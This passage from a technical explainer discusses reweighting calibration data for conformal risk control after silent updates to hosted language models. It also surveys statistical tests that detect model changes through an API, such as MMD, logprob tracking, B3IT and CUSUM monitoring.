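*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a further case that may involve a real silent update. The experiment used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to evaluate other AI agents. In May 2026 the evaluator clearly influenced the agents' preferences in all eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, the measured influence was exactly zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance,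 but eight identical zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment's own software, such as a parser that no longer recognised the evaluator's replies. Either cause would be a reason for a developer to recheck a stale threshold.

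## Reweighting old calibration data to match the new model

Labelled answers from the old model may still be useful after an update. A developer can give more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that the new model produces more often, just as a pollster who reaches too few young voters gives each young respondent more weight. The right weights for a particular change restore the guarantee in full, but they are hard to find. Fixed weights that favor recent examples leave an unknown distance term in the risk bound.

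### Weights for a change in the questions

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced such weights for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of the right answer for any given input stays the same. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If payroll questions made up 5% of the calibration set and now make up 20% of questions, each payroll question gets a weight of 4 and every other question gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

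Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to conformal risk control (CRC) for losses between 0 and B. For a new input x, the rule takes the smallest λ with

$$\frac{w(X_1)L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w(X_n)L_n(\lambda)+w(x)B}{w(X_1)+\dots+w(X_n)+w(x)}\le\alpha.$$

With this rule, the expected loss on the new input is at most α for any number of examples. The proof is the same as for ordinary CRC, except that it uses a weighted average instead of a plain one. The weights are needed because, given the bag of n + 1 loss curves, the probability that example i's curve is the last one is proportional to that example's weight. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability and show that independent examples have it if everything possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one.

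The threshold now depends on the new question. A payroll question has a weight of 4, so its B term contributes about 0.4% instead of 0.1%, and the tool uses a slightly more conservative threshold for it. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the threshold, because the constant cancels.

To test the method, Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements and resampled the test data to shift the distributions of two of them. Across 5,000 random splits with a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test points. Reweighting with the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled test points raised it to 91.0%. However, reweighting is far easier with five numerical measurements than with text.

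Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version for any kind of shift. Let w_i be the likelihood ratio for the complete example i, including its label, and suppose that no ratio exceeds a known bound W. The rule is then

$$\frac{w_1L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w_nL_n(\lambda)+WB}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

This is ordinary CRC applied to the weighted losses, which still never rise with λ and never exceed WB. Their average under the old distribution equals the average of the unweighted losses under the new one, so a bound on the weighted average also applies to the new model's risk. The weights have to be on the right scale because the rule divides by n + 1 rather than by their sum. A large W also makes the rule more conservative. With 999 examples and a 5% target, W = 10 uses up one percentage point of the target, and above W = 50 the tool has to abstain on everything.

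In principle, this version applies to every silent update. But its weights depend on the labels, so the developer would have to know how much more often the new model is confidently wrong, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the old data.

### Is a model update a covariate shift?

Whether reweighting works depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the question alone and users keep asking the same kinds of questions, every weight is 1 and the weighted rule returns the old threshold. But a different model now answers those questions, so the loss on a given question has a new distribution. This violates the covariate shift assumption, and the weights do not correct for it.

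Now let the input be the question and the answer together, with the mark "right" or "wrong" as the label. Whether "1912" is the right answer to a question about a company's founding doesn't depend on which model wrote it. An update then changes only how often each pair of question and answer occurs, which is a covariate shift. Since the questions keep their distribution, their probabilities cancel, and the weight of a stored answer a to question q is

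$$w(q,a)=\frac{g(a\mid q)}{f(a\mid q)},$$

the probability that the new model g gives this answer divided by the probability that the old model f gave it. Suppose f answered "1912", which is right, with probability 0.6 and "1921" with probability 0.4, while g gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A stored "1912" gets a weight of 1.5 and a stored "1921" gets 0.25. The weighted rate of wrong answers to this question is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which is g's true rate.

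Reweighting also requires the old marks to still be valid. They aren't if the right answer has changed since calibration or if a new judge would mark more strictly. The stored question also has to include everything the model saw, such as earlier messages and retrieved documents, because any of these could affect both the answer and whether it is right.

The tool's loss also depends on confidence, which changes with the model, so the developer has to replace each stored confidence with the one the new system would attach to the same answer. Suppose the confidence is the model's probability for the whole answer, and a stored wrong answer has probability 0.50 under f and 0.85 under g. Its weight is 0.85/0.50 = 1.7, and its new confidence of 0.85 makes it count as a loss at λ = 0.80. With its old confidence, it would still count as an abstention and add no loss at any weight.

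Sometimes the developer only needs to recompute the confidences. In the earlier example of an update that raised confidence without improving accuracy, the tool's risk at 0.80 rose from 4.9% to 9.8%. If the tool always uses the model's most probable answer and the update left all 999 of those answers unchanged, every weight is 1 and every old mark remains valid. After recomputing the confidences with g, the developer would find 98 wrong answers above 0.80, and ordinary CRC on the new losses would raise the threshold as far as necessary.

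### Overlap between the models' answers

Reweighting can only change how much each of the old model's answers counts. If the old model would never have given 3% of the new model's answers, the weighted data contain no information about those answers, and the risk can exceed α by up to three percentage points. An update that introduces a new type of mistake is therefore the hardest to correct for.

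This problem is extreme when a tool always uses the most probable answer. The stored answer then has a weight of 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they disagree, and when they disagree, the new answer has no counterpart in the old data. The weighted calibration set therefore covers only the questions whose answers didn't change with the update, which are probably easier than the rest.

Random sampling helps in theory, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. But the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. If g makes each token of an answer 10% more probable than f did, the weight is about 1.6 for a five-token answer and about 13,800 for a hundred-token answer. The method is therefore more realistic for short answers, such as a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice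 option.

The average weight in the calibration set is a partial check on overlap. If f could have given every answer that g gives, the weights average 1 over f's answers. A calibration average well below 1 suggests that g often gives answers that f never or almost never gave. The average can also be low because a sample of 999 may not include very rare answers with enormous weights.

### Getting the two probabilities

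To reweight the stored answers, the developer needs the probability of each one under both the old model f and the new model g. After a silent update, f is usually unavailable, so the developer must have saved its logprobs (the logarithms of its token probabilities) during calibration. To get g's probabilities, the developer needs an API that returns logprobs for text another model wrote. APIs that return logprobs only for newly generated text can't do this, and some return none at all.

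The weighted rule for covariate shift also contains w(x), the weight of the new answer. To compute it, the developer would have to query the retired model for the probability of an answer it never generated. The rule with a bound W avoids this by replacing w(x) with W, the largest weight any answer could have. But the developer must then know W, and the stored answers can't show how large the weight is for other answers.

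Even accurate logprobs may not give the probability that the API returns a given answer. A new safety filter that blocks some answers changes what the API returns but not the model's logprobs. If the provider routes requests to two variants, the weight requires an average probability over both, but each response carries the logprobs of only one. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the logprobs of the final answer depend on the reasoning it happened to produce, while the weight requires an average over all the reasoning it might have produced.

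A company that measures confidence by agreement among repeated samples could estimate the weights from those samples instead. If the stored answer appeared in eight of ten old samples and appears in four of ten new ones, its estimated weight is 0.5. This estimate is crude and applies only to a tool that shows one answer drawn at random. For a tool that shows the most common answer, the weight depends on the probability that the stored answer wins the vote, which is hard to estimate from a single set of ten samples.

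All these methods require running the new model on the stored questions, so the developer could also collect its answers. Reweighting therefore saves only the work of grading those answers, which is considerable when a doctor or lawyer has to do it but very small when a script can compare each answer with a key.

### The same problem in off-policy prediction

Statisticians have studied this problem as off-policy prediction. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in a given context. The aim is to predict the outcomes under a new policy from records of contexts, the old policy's actions and their outcomes. For a language model, the question is the context, the model is the policy, the answer is the action, and the mark is the outcome.

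In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) build prediction sets for the outcome under a new policy by weighting records collected under an old one. Each weight is the ratio of the outcome's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Both probabilities are averaged over the actions each policy might take, because the prediction is made before the action is known. The coverage guarantee assumes that the policies overlap and that no unmeasured factor influences both action and outcome. It also requires the new policy to be known, although the old one can be estimated from the records. After a silent update, a developer is in the opposite position, with plenty of data on the old model and little on the new one.

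*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) makes the stronger overlap assumption that the old policy chose every possible action with at least some fixed minimum probability in every context. This is reasonable for a doctor choosing between two drugs. But probabilities add up to 1, so a minimum of 1% allows at most 100 possible actions, far fewer than the texts a language model can write.

The method works better when the person who calibrates also designs the change. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) use samples from an unfiltered language model alone to calibrate a system that keeps only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. The ratio is 0 for an answer that fails this filter. For an answer that passes, it is 1 divided by the share of answers that pass. They also give the system a fixed probability β of abstaining before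 it applies the filter. Abstentions always pass, so that share is at least β and the ratio never exceeds 1/β. With β = 0.1 and 999 examples, the allowance for the unseen example is one percentage point. In practice, they must estimate the share that passes from a limited number of samples for each question. Their proof then covers an approximation that gets closer to the real system as the number of samples increases.

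In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe old policy to decide how far an untested new one may depart from it, with a finite-sample guarantee. A provider could use this method to limit its own updates before release, but an API customer cannot control how far the new model departs from the old one.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled outputs

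Without logprobs, a developer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the method for inputs in general. Put the two sets of outputs together, and let p(x) be the classifier's probability that output x is new. The estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)},$$

up to a constant, which cancels in the rule for covariate shift. The new outputs need no marks, so a company can collect them from ordinary traffic. It does have to know roughly when the update happened.

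Reweighting depends heavily on which features of the outputs the classifier is given. In the earlier example of the more confident model, the only feature might be whether the tool answers at λ = 0.80. The tool answered 599 of 999 questions before the update and 749 afterwards, so each answered question gets a weight of 749/599, or about 1.25, and each abstention gets 250/400, or about 0.63.

| At λ = 0.80 | Old count | Estimated weight | Weighted count | True new count |
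|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers, model right | 550 | 1.25 | 688 | 651 |
| Tool answers, model wrong | 49 | 1.25 | 61 | 98 |
| Tool abstains, model right | 299 | 0.63 | 187 | 198 |
| Tool abstains, model wrong | 101 | 0.63 | 63 | 52 |

The weighted data give an estimated risk of 61/999, or 6.1%, while the true risk is 9.8%. They match the new model's number of answers, but their share of wrong answers is still 8.2%. That share has risen to 13.1% in the new model, because the update also made the model more confident in its wrong answers.

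With these weights, the CRC rule allows 38 old wrong answers instead of 49, so it raises the threshold. But the old model gave 30 wrong answers at 0.85, so the new threshold is at most 0.85, where the new model still gives 90 wrong answers. Even after correcting for the update with a method supported by a theorem, the company would still have a risk of at least 9%.

Using the exact confidence as the input wouldn't solve the problem, because the weighting would then rely on an answer with a confidence of 0.90 being as likely to be wrong as before. A full description, with the question and the text of the answer, makes the premise of covariate shift true but makes the ratio much harder to estimate. In the earlier example of a model that starts to open every reply with "Certainly", a good classifier would recognise every old output as old, and all the weights would go to zero. The developer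 needs a description detailed enough to determine how likely an answer is to be wrong but coarse enough to leave usable weights, and can't check the first requirement with unlabelled data.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios directly from text, so they turn each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and train the classifier on those lists. Because the ratios can still be extreme, they also replace the new example's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

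### The cost of uneven and inaccurate weights

Even correct weights reduce the amount of information in a calibration set, because a few heavy examples can dominate the average. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, gives the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

With the weights in the table, the 999 examples have an effective sample size of about 913. If 20 answers instead had a weight of 25 and the other 979 had a weight of 0.5, it would be about 77. For a new answer that also has a weight of 25, the B term would then take up 2.5 points of the 5% target, and a single wrong answer among the 20 would take up almost all the rest. In the experiment with wing sections, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without them, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

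The overall effective sample size can be misleading for a tool that abstains. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies question answering in which the system must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping the selective error rate below a limit. In one family of simulations, the number of labels needed had a rank correlation of 0.026 with the overall effective sample size and 0.936 with a similar measure restricted to the questions answered. This makes sense for CRC too, because an abstention has no loss, so even a heavy weight on it matters only through the total weight.

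Errors in the weights do more harm than unevenness because they bias the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, the estimated risk is off by at most B times the average absolute error of the weights. In the table, that average error is 0.096 and the estimate is off by 0.037. For prediction sets, Taufiq and colleagues prove that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error. A developer can't compute either bound from unlabelled data, because the true weights depend on the change in how often the model is confidently wrong.

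Neither Angelopoulos and colleagues nor Aldirawi and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee for CRC with estimated weights, and both leave it to future work. Aldirawi and colleagues cover losses that can rise with λ, such as a loss for the selective error rate, if the weights are known and bounded by W. Their guarantee then includes an extra term proportional to W. With 1,000 examples and 100 candidate thresholds, this term is 5.6 percentage points for W = 1 and about 11 for W = 2, and both are too large for a 5% target.

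Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for their problem, no amount of data lets a procedure succeed for every possible shift if the developer knows only an upper bound on the weights. They therefore assume that the shift changes only the proportions of groups fixed in advance. Across 1,024 simulated settings, their method could certify a threshold in 583 when it had the true weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified a threshold that violated the limits. A simpler method that treated the estimated weights as exact clearly violated them in 662 settings.

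### Tests on language models

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the situation closest to a hosted tool's. Its method splits a long answer into separate claims and removes those with low scores, so that at most 10% of the filtered answers still contain a false claim. As unlabeled outputs arrive, it updates its estimate of the likelihood ratio by combining several estimators, which cover different lengths of past time.

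In CoFact, the input consists of the question, the response and the claims. Hu and colleagues assume that the marks keep the same distribution given this input and that the ratio is bounded, which would allow the model to change as well as the questions. They also assume that the ratio has the form of a logistic regression. But their experiments change only the mix of questions.

| Data | Method | Answers without a false claim (target 90%) | Claims kept |
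|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Unweighted | 81–83% | 91% |
| Medical questions | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
| Short biographies | Unweighted | 88% | 78% |
| Short biographies | CoFact | 90% | 75% |

These figures come from simulations of four patterns of change over 2,000 steps. Hu and colleagues also used real questions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150.

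Its theorem bounds the gap between the target and the average rate of bad answers over T steps. For a single abrupt change, the bound is roughly 1/√T + 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 999 calibration examples, 1/√n is 3.2 percentage points. The average over a long run can also be close to the target even if the rate of bad answers is high just after a silent update, when the harm occurs.

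Lin and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed the subject of the questions. They calibrated 16 open models on one subject of the MMLU exam and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models missed the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. The weights raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but they made the prediction sets modestly larger. The weights are computed from the questions alone, so they would all equal 1 if the model were updated and the questions stayed the same.

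In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2025) train a model on one field after another, so the model changes. They handle that change by calibrating on fresh outputs from the final model, and use weights only to match the mix of fields in the test questions.

| Work | What changes | Where the weights come from |
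|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Questions | Classifier on the meaning of the questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions | Known, or estimated for groups fixed in advance |
| Hu and colleagues | Questions in the experiments; the theory also allows a new model | Unmarked outputs, with continual updates |
| Zhou and Cheng | Model and mix of fields | Estimated mix of fields, after calibration on the final model |
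| Emmenegger and colleagues | A filter on the model's answers | The developer's own filter rule |

None of these experiments reweights one model's answers to represent another's. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests what happens without weights, by calibrating on claims from GPT-4 and filtering the outputs of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of factual outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods seemed robust to the change of model, but with much lower power, the paper's measure of how useful the filtered output remains. GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B probably differ more than successive versions of one hosted model do, so a lack of overlap would be a bigger problem for reweighting here than after a typical update.

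## Detecting an update through the API

A developer who can't keep a hosted model fixed can still try to detect when it changes, and most of the remedies so far depend on this. Reweighting old data with a classifier requires a rough date for the update, the worst-case bound for decaying weights requires the number of labelled examples since the last change, and recalibrating requires knowing when to do it. If the provider doesn't announce the update, the API's responses are the only evidence of it.

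### The test and its two errors

Let P be the distribution of the served model's responses to some set of prompts at the time of calibration, and Q the distribution now. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) detect changes to a model with a statistical test of the hypothesis that P = Q. The test needs no labels because P and Q here, unlike in earlier sections, don't include the right answers.

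The test can raise a false alarm when P = Q or miss a change when P ≠ Q. The developer chooses the acceptable probability of a false alarm, often 5%. The probability of detecting a change, called the power of the test, depends on the change. The same test can have 99% power against a switch to a different model and hardly any against a slight adjustment.

The tests compute a distance between a sample of old responses and a sample of new ones. Many of them use a permutation test to judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. The permutation test pools the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the developer concludes that the model has changed. This works because the old and new responses are exchangeable if nothing has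 changed, which makes the real split equivalent to a random one. The proof behind conformal risk control (CRC) uses similar reasoning.

Researchers built many of these tests to check whether a reseller serves the model it advertises, using the maker's own API as the reference. To detect a silent update by the maker itself, the developer has to use stored responses as the reference. These should date from the same days as the calibration set, because responses collected a week later may already come from the updated model.

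### Comparing samples of text

In model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, the developer sends each of about 25 prompts some ten times to the old model and ten times to the new one. For two responses to the same prompt, the similarity k is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\left[k(\text{old},\text{old}')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(\text{new},\text{new}')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(\text{old},\text{new})\right],$$

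where old and old′ are two separate responses from the old model, and likewise for the new one. The distance is close to zero if old responses resemble new ones as much as responses from the same model resemble each other.

Gao and colleagues tried this on open Llama and Mistral models that they had quantised or watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written). With ten responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test also had more than 50% power against a model fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, even though the prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. This suggests that prompts unrelated to the training data can reveal a change to the weights.

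*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for small quantised models. Power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

Comparing responses position by position can also miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose the old model answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and an update makes it answer "New Angeles" or "Los York" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero. Other measures of similarity avoid this problem but may need many more responses.

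Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up for a developer who wants to test every hour.

### The logprobs of one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by using logprobs. These show how likely the alternatives to the sampled token were, so each response carries much more information than the token alone.

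The method sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token, along with the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Identical requests return slightly different logprobs because the provider processes them in different batches and on different machines. The developer therefore repeats the request, for example ten times before and ten times after a possible update. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest logprob on that list. It then averages each token's logprob over the old responses and over the new ones. The distance between the two sets of responses is the mean absolute difference between these averages over all tokens, and a permutation test shows whether it is larger than chance would explain.

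To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a larger distance for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

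Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting short runs of LoRA fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many APIs don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the output tokens. It relies on prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the response.

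A language model gives each possible next token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the first leads the second by d, the model picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

at temperature T. In a tie, d is 0 and each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. Now let an update give one of them a lead of 0.01. At T = 1, its probability rises to 50.25%, and a developer would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. If one token already leads by a wide margin, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model picks that token every time both before and after the update.

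Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to zero if a single token is most likely. If several tokens tie for most likely, the ratio goes to infinity for almost every small change to the weights.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and serving noise makes near-ties behave like ties. Of 20,000 very short prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 worked. B3IT finds such prompts by sending each candidate three times at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one output. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. At each later check, it samples each prompt three times and measures the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the five prompts.

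The average is necessary because three samples are too few to show reliably whether one prompt's tie has broken. If two tokens are still equally likely, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie.

The table compares the costs of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. The first three rows come from the logprob study, and the last three from the B3IT study.

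| Study | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking, five models | Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Logprob tracking, five models | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Logprob tracking, five models | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT, nine models | B3IT | about 0.9 | $2.20 |
| B3IT, nine models | Model equality testing at temperature zero, similar cost | 0.61 | about $2.20 |
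| B3IT, nine models | Model equality testing at temperature zero, larger budget | 0.88 | $67 |

The two studies' figures for model equality testing aren't comparable because the studies used different models, ranges of alterations and test settings. All the altered models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

### Which endpoints a developer can test

Logprob tracking is the cheapest method, but few endpoints support it. Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. A provider can also make the method more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted one.

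B3IT found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how long it searched and whether it included reasoning models. The sample left out the most expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for leading closed models. Two endpoints hid the reasoning that the model produced before its answer, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

A newer method uses only ordinary text. A language model asked to pick a random number tends to favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) base a test on this difference, using five prompts that ask for a random letter, number or colour. They collect 1,000 reference responses per prompt and later compare them with 50 new ones, using a chi-squared test on the counts. They then combine the five p-values so that the smallest has the most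 influence, since a change may show up on only one or two prompts.

The study tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by substituting each one for each of the others. The average p-value was below 0.005 for all 240 pairs, even for successive versions such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. The method is therefore a good way to detect that an alias now refers to a new model, but the study didn't include changes as small as those in TinyChange. For the four models in the cost analysis, one audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so hourly audits would cost about $26 to $420 a year.

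### Changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour during the second half of 2025. Over a combined 42.8 endpoint-years, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
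| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so the average rate is a poor estimate for a developer who uses a closed model from its maker. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year if changes occur independently and at a constant rate. One suspected change was in OpenAI's GPT-4o as hosted by Azure.

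The word "suspected" matters, because nobody outside the providers knows what really changed. The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them, and counted a change only if the distance was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule probably missed small changes, including any on OpenAI's endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. (Abraham and Bucknall describe their work on disclosure as a complement to such tests.)

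In a separate study of 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT flagged changes on eight. A public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Two other flagged endpoints, at other hosts, served a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced a few days earlier, so those hosts may have made the same switch. The rate of change was higher than in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change.

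### Alarms without added risk

An alarm is a good reason to stop relying on the old guarantee, but it doesn't mean the tool now gives more wrong answers. One of the 37 suspected changes, for example, seems to have been superficial. The text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to the tokenizer.

The size of the distance is only a rough guide to how much harm an update does. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of endpoints explained about 39% of the variance in the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Some pairs had a large MMD but nearly equal accuracy, often because both models failed almost every problem in different ways.

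*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relation for DeepSeek models on seven hosted routes. The average distance from a trusted reference had little detectable association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But routes with occasional extreme deviations had lower pass rates as the model did more tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. Seven routes are too few to settle either point. Still, an occasional fault has more chances to do damage in a long task, so a developer whose tool runs long tasks shouldn't look only at averages.

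Tests also react to very small changes in how a model is served. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a system prompt to five small open models without changing their weights. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 10 of 15 cases, including three where the added prompt was a single blank space.

Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false positives because they want to know whether the provider is serving the weights it advertises. Their own test records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as one of three calendar services, and it raised an alarm in only 1 of the 15 cases. But a new prompt can make a stale threshold unsafe even if the weights stay the same, as the reasoning prompt did for Qwen3-4B. A test unaffected by system prompts could miss such a change, so a CRC user may be better off with the more sensitive test and its extra alarms.

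None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. The alarm can be the same whether the provider replaced the model or changed only the system prompt.

### Changes that a test can miss

If a test raises no alarm, the developer can't conclude that the risk is unchanged. This result shows only that the distance on the prompts tested was too small for that test to detect. The bounds on risk require an upper limit on the distance, which the result doesn't provide.

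The choice of prompts matters most when something other than the weights changes. Fine-tuning or quantisation usually affects all of a model's weights, so it could plausibly change the response even to a prompt as simple as "x". But a single letter may never trigger a new safety filter, and a text prompt can't reveal a fault in how a model processes images.

Other changes appear only after the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens responses at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such changes rare, but if a tool reads the answer from the end of a long response, stopping too early could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

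Routing can also hide a change. Wang and colleagues mixed responses from GPT-4o with responses from the smaller GPT-4o mini, and their test no longer detected the mixing once GPT-4o handled half of the requests. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of requests, so a test with this sensitivity would probably have missed it. Because the routing was sticky, all the monitoring requests might also have reached the right servers. Caching can hide a change too, since a provider that stores responses to repeated prompts could keep returning the old model's responses after an update.

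A developer can reduce these gaps by testing with many questions from the tool's own task. If an update changes the answers to 3% of questions from right to confidently wrong, a test set of 25 questions has a 47% chance of containing none of the affected ones, and a set of 100 still has about a 5% chance.

Another option is to monitor the outputs the tool already produces. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of generated text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the Kolmogorov distance. A company could apply the same test to the question-answering tool's confidences.

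In the earlier example of an update that makes the model more confident, the share of questions that the tool answers rises from 60% to 75%. With 200 new questions, this difference is more than four times its standard error. The share could also rise because users have started to ask easier questions. Rerunning the calibration questions would rule this out, but it takes extra requests. Without labels, neither check can detect an update that makes more answers wrong while leaving the confidences the same.

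### Testing every hour

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable if the developer runs it once. But a developer who runs it every hour, or 8,760 times a year, can expect about 440 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that the common practice of repeating such a test after every new observation raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

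The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each hourly test then needs a p-value of about 1 in 175,000. A permutation test with ten old and ten new responses can't produce one that small, however large the change. There are 184,756 ways to split twenty responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same distance, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 92,000. The developer would need larger samples, which cost more.

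Li instead uses a method based on betting, which allows a check after every observation. To see how it works, suppose the tool has always answered 60% of questions. Start with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bet that the share has risen to 75%. Multiply the fortune by 1.25 whenever the tool answers and by 0.625 whenever it abstains. If the share is still 60%, the bet is fair, because

$$0.6 \times 1.25 + 0.4 \times 0.625 = 1.$$

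By Ville's inequality, a fortune built from fair bets has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. The company can therefore check the fortune as often as it likes and raise an alarm at 20. If the share is 75% from the start, the fortune typically reaches 20 after about 60 questions.

In this simple version, the fortune tends to shrink while nothing changes, and after a month without an update it would be too small to recover in time. CUSUM, a classic method that Chauvin and colleagues suggest for future work, solves this by never letting the fortune fall below 1. The guarantee is then that the average number of questions between false alarms is at least the threshold. For a tool that gets 10,000 questions a day, a threshold of 3.65 million means at most about one false alarm a year on average. An update like the one in the example would trigger an alarm after roughly 300 questions, or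 about three quarters of an hour.

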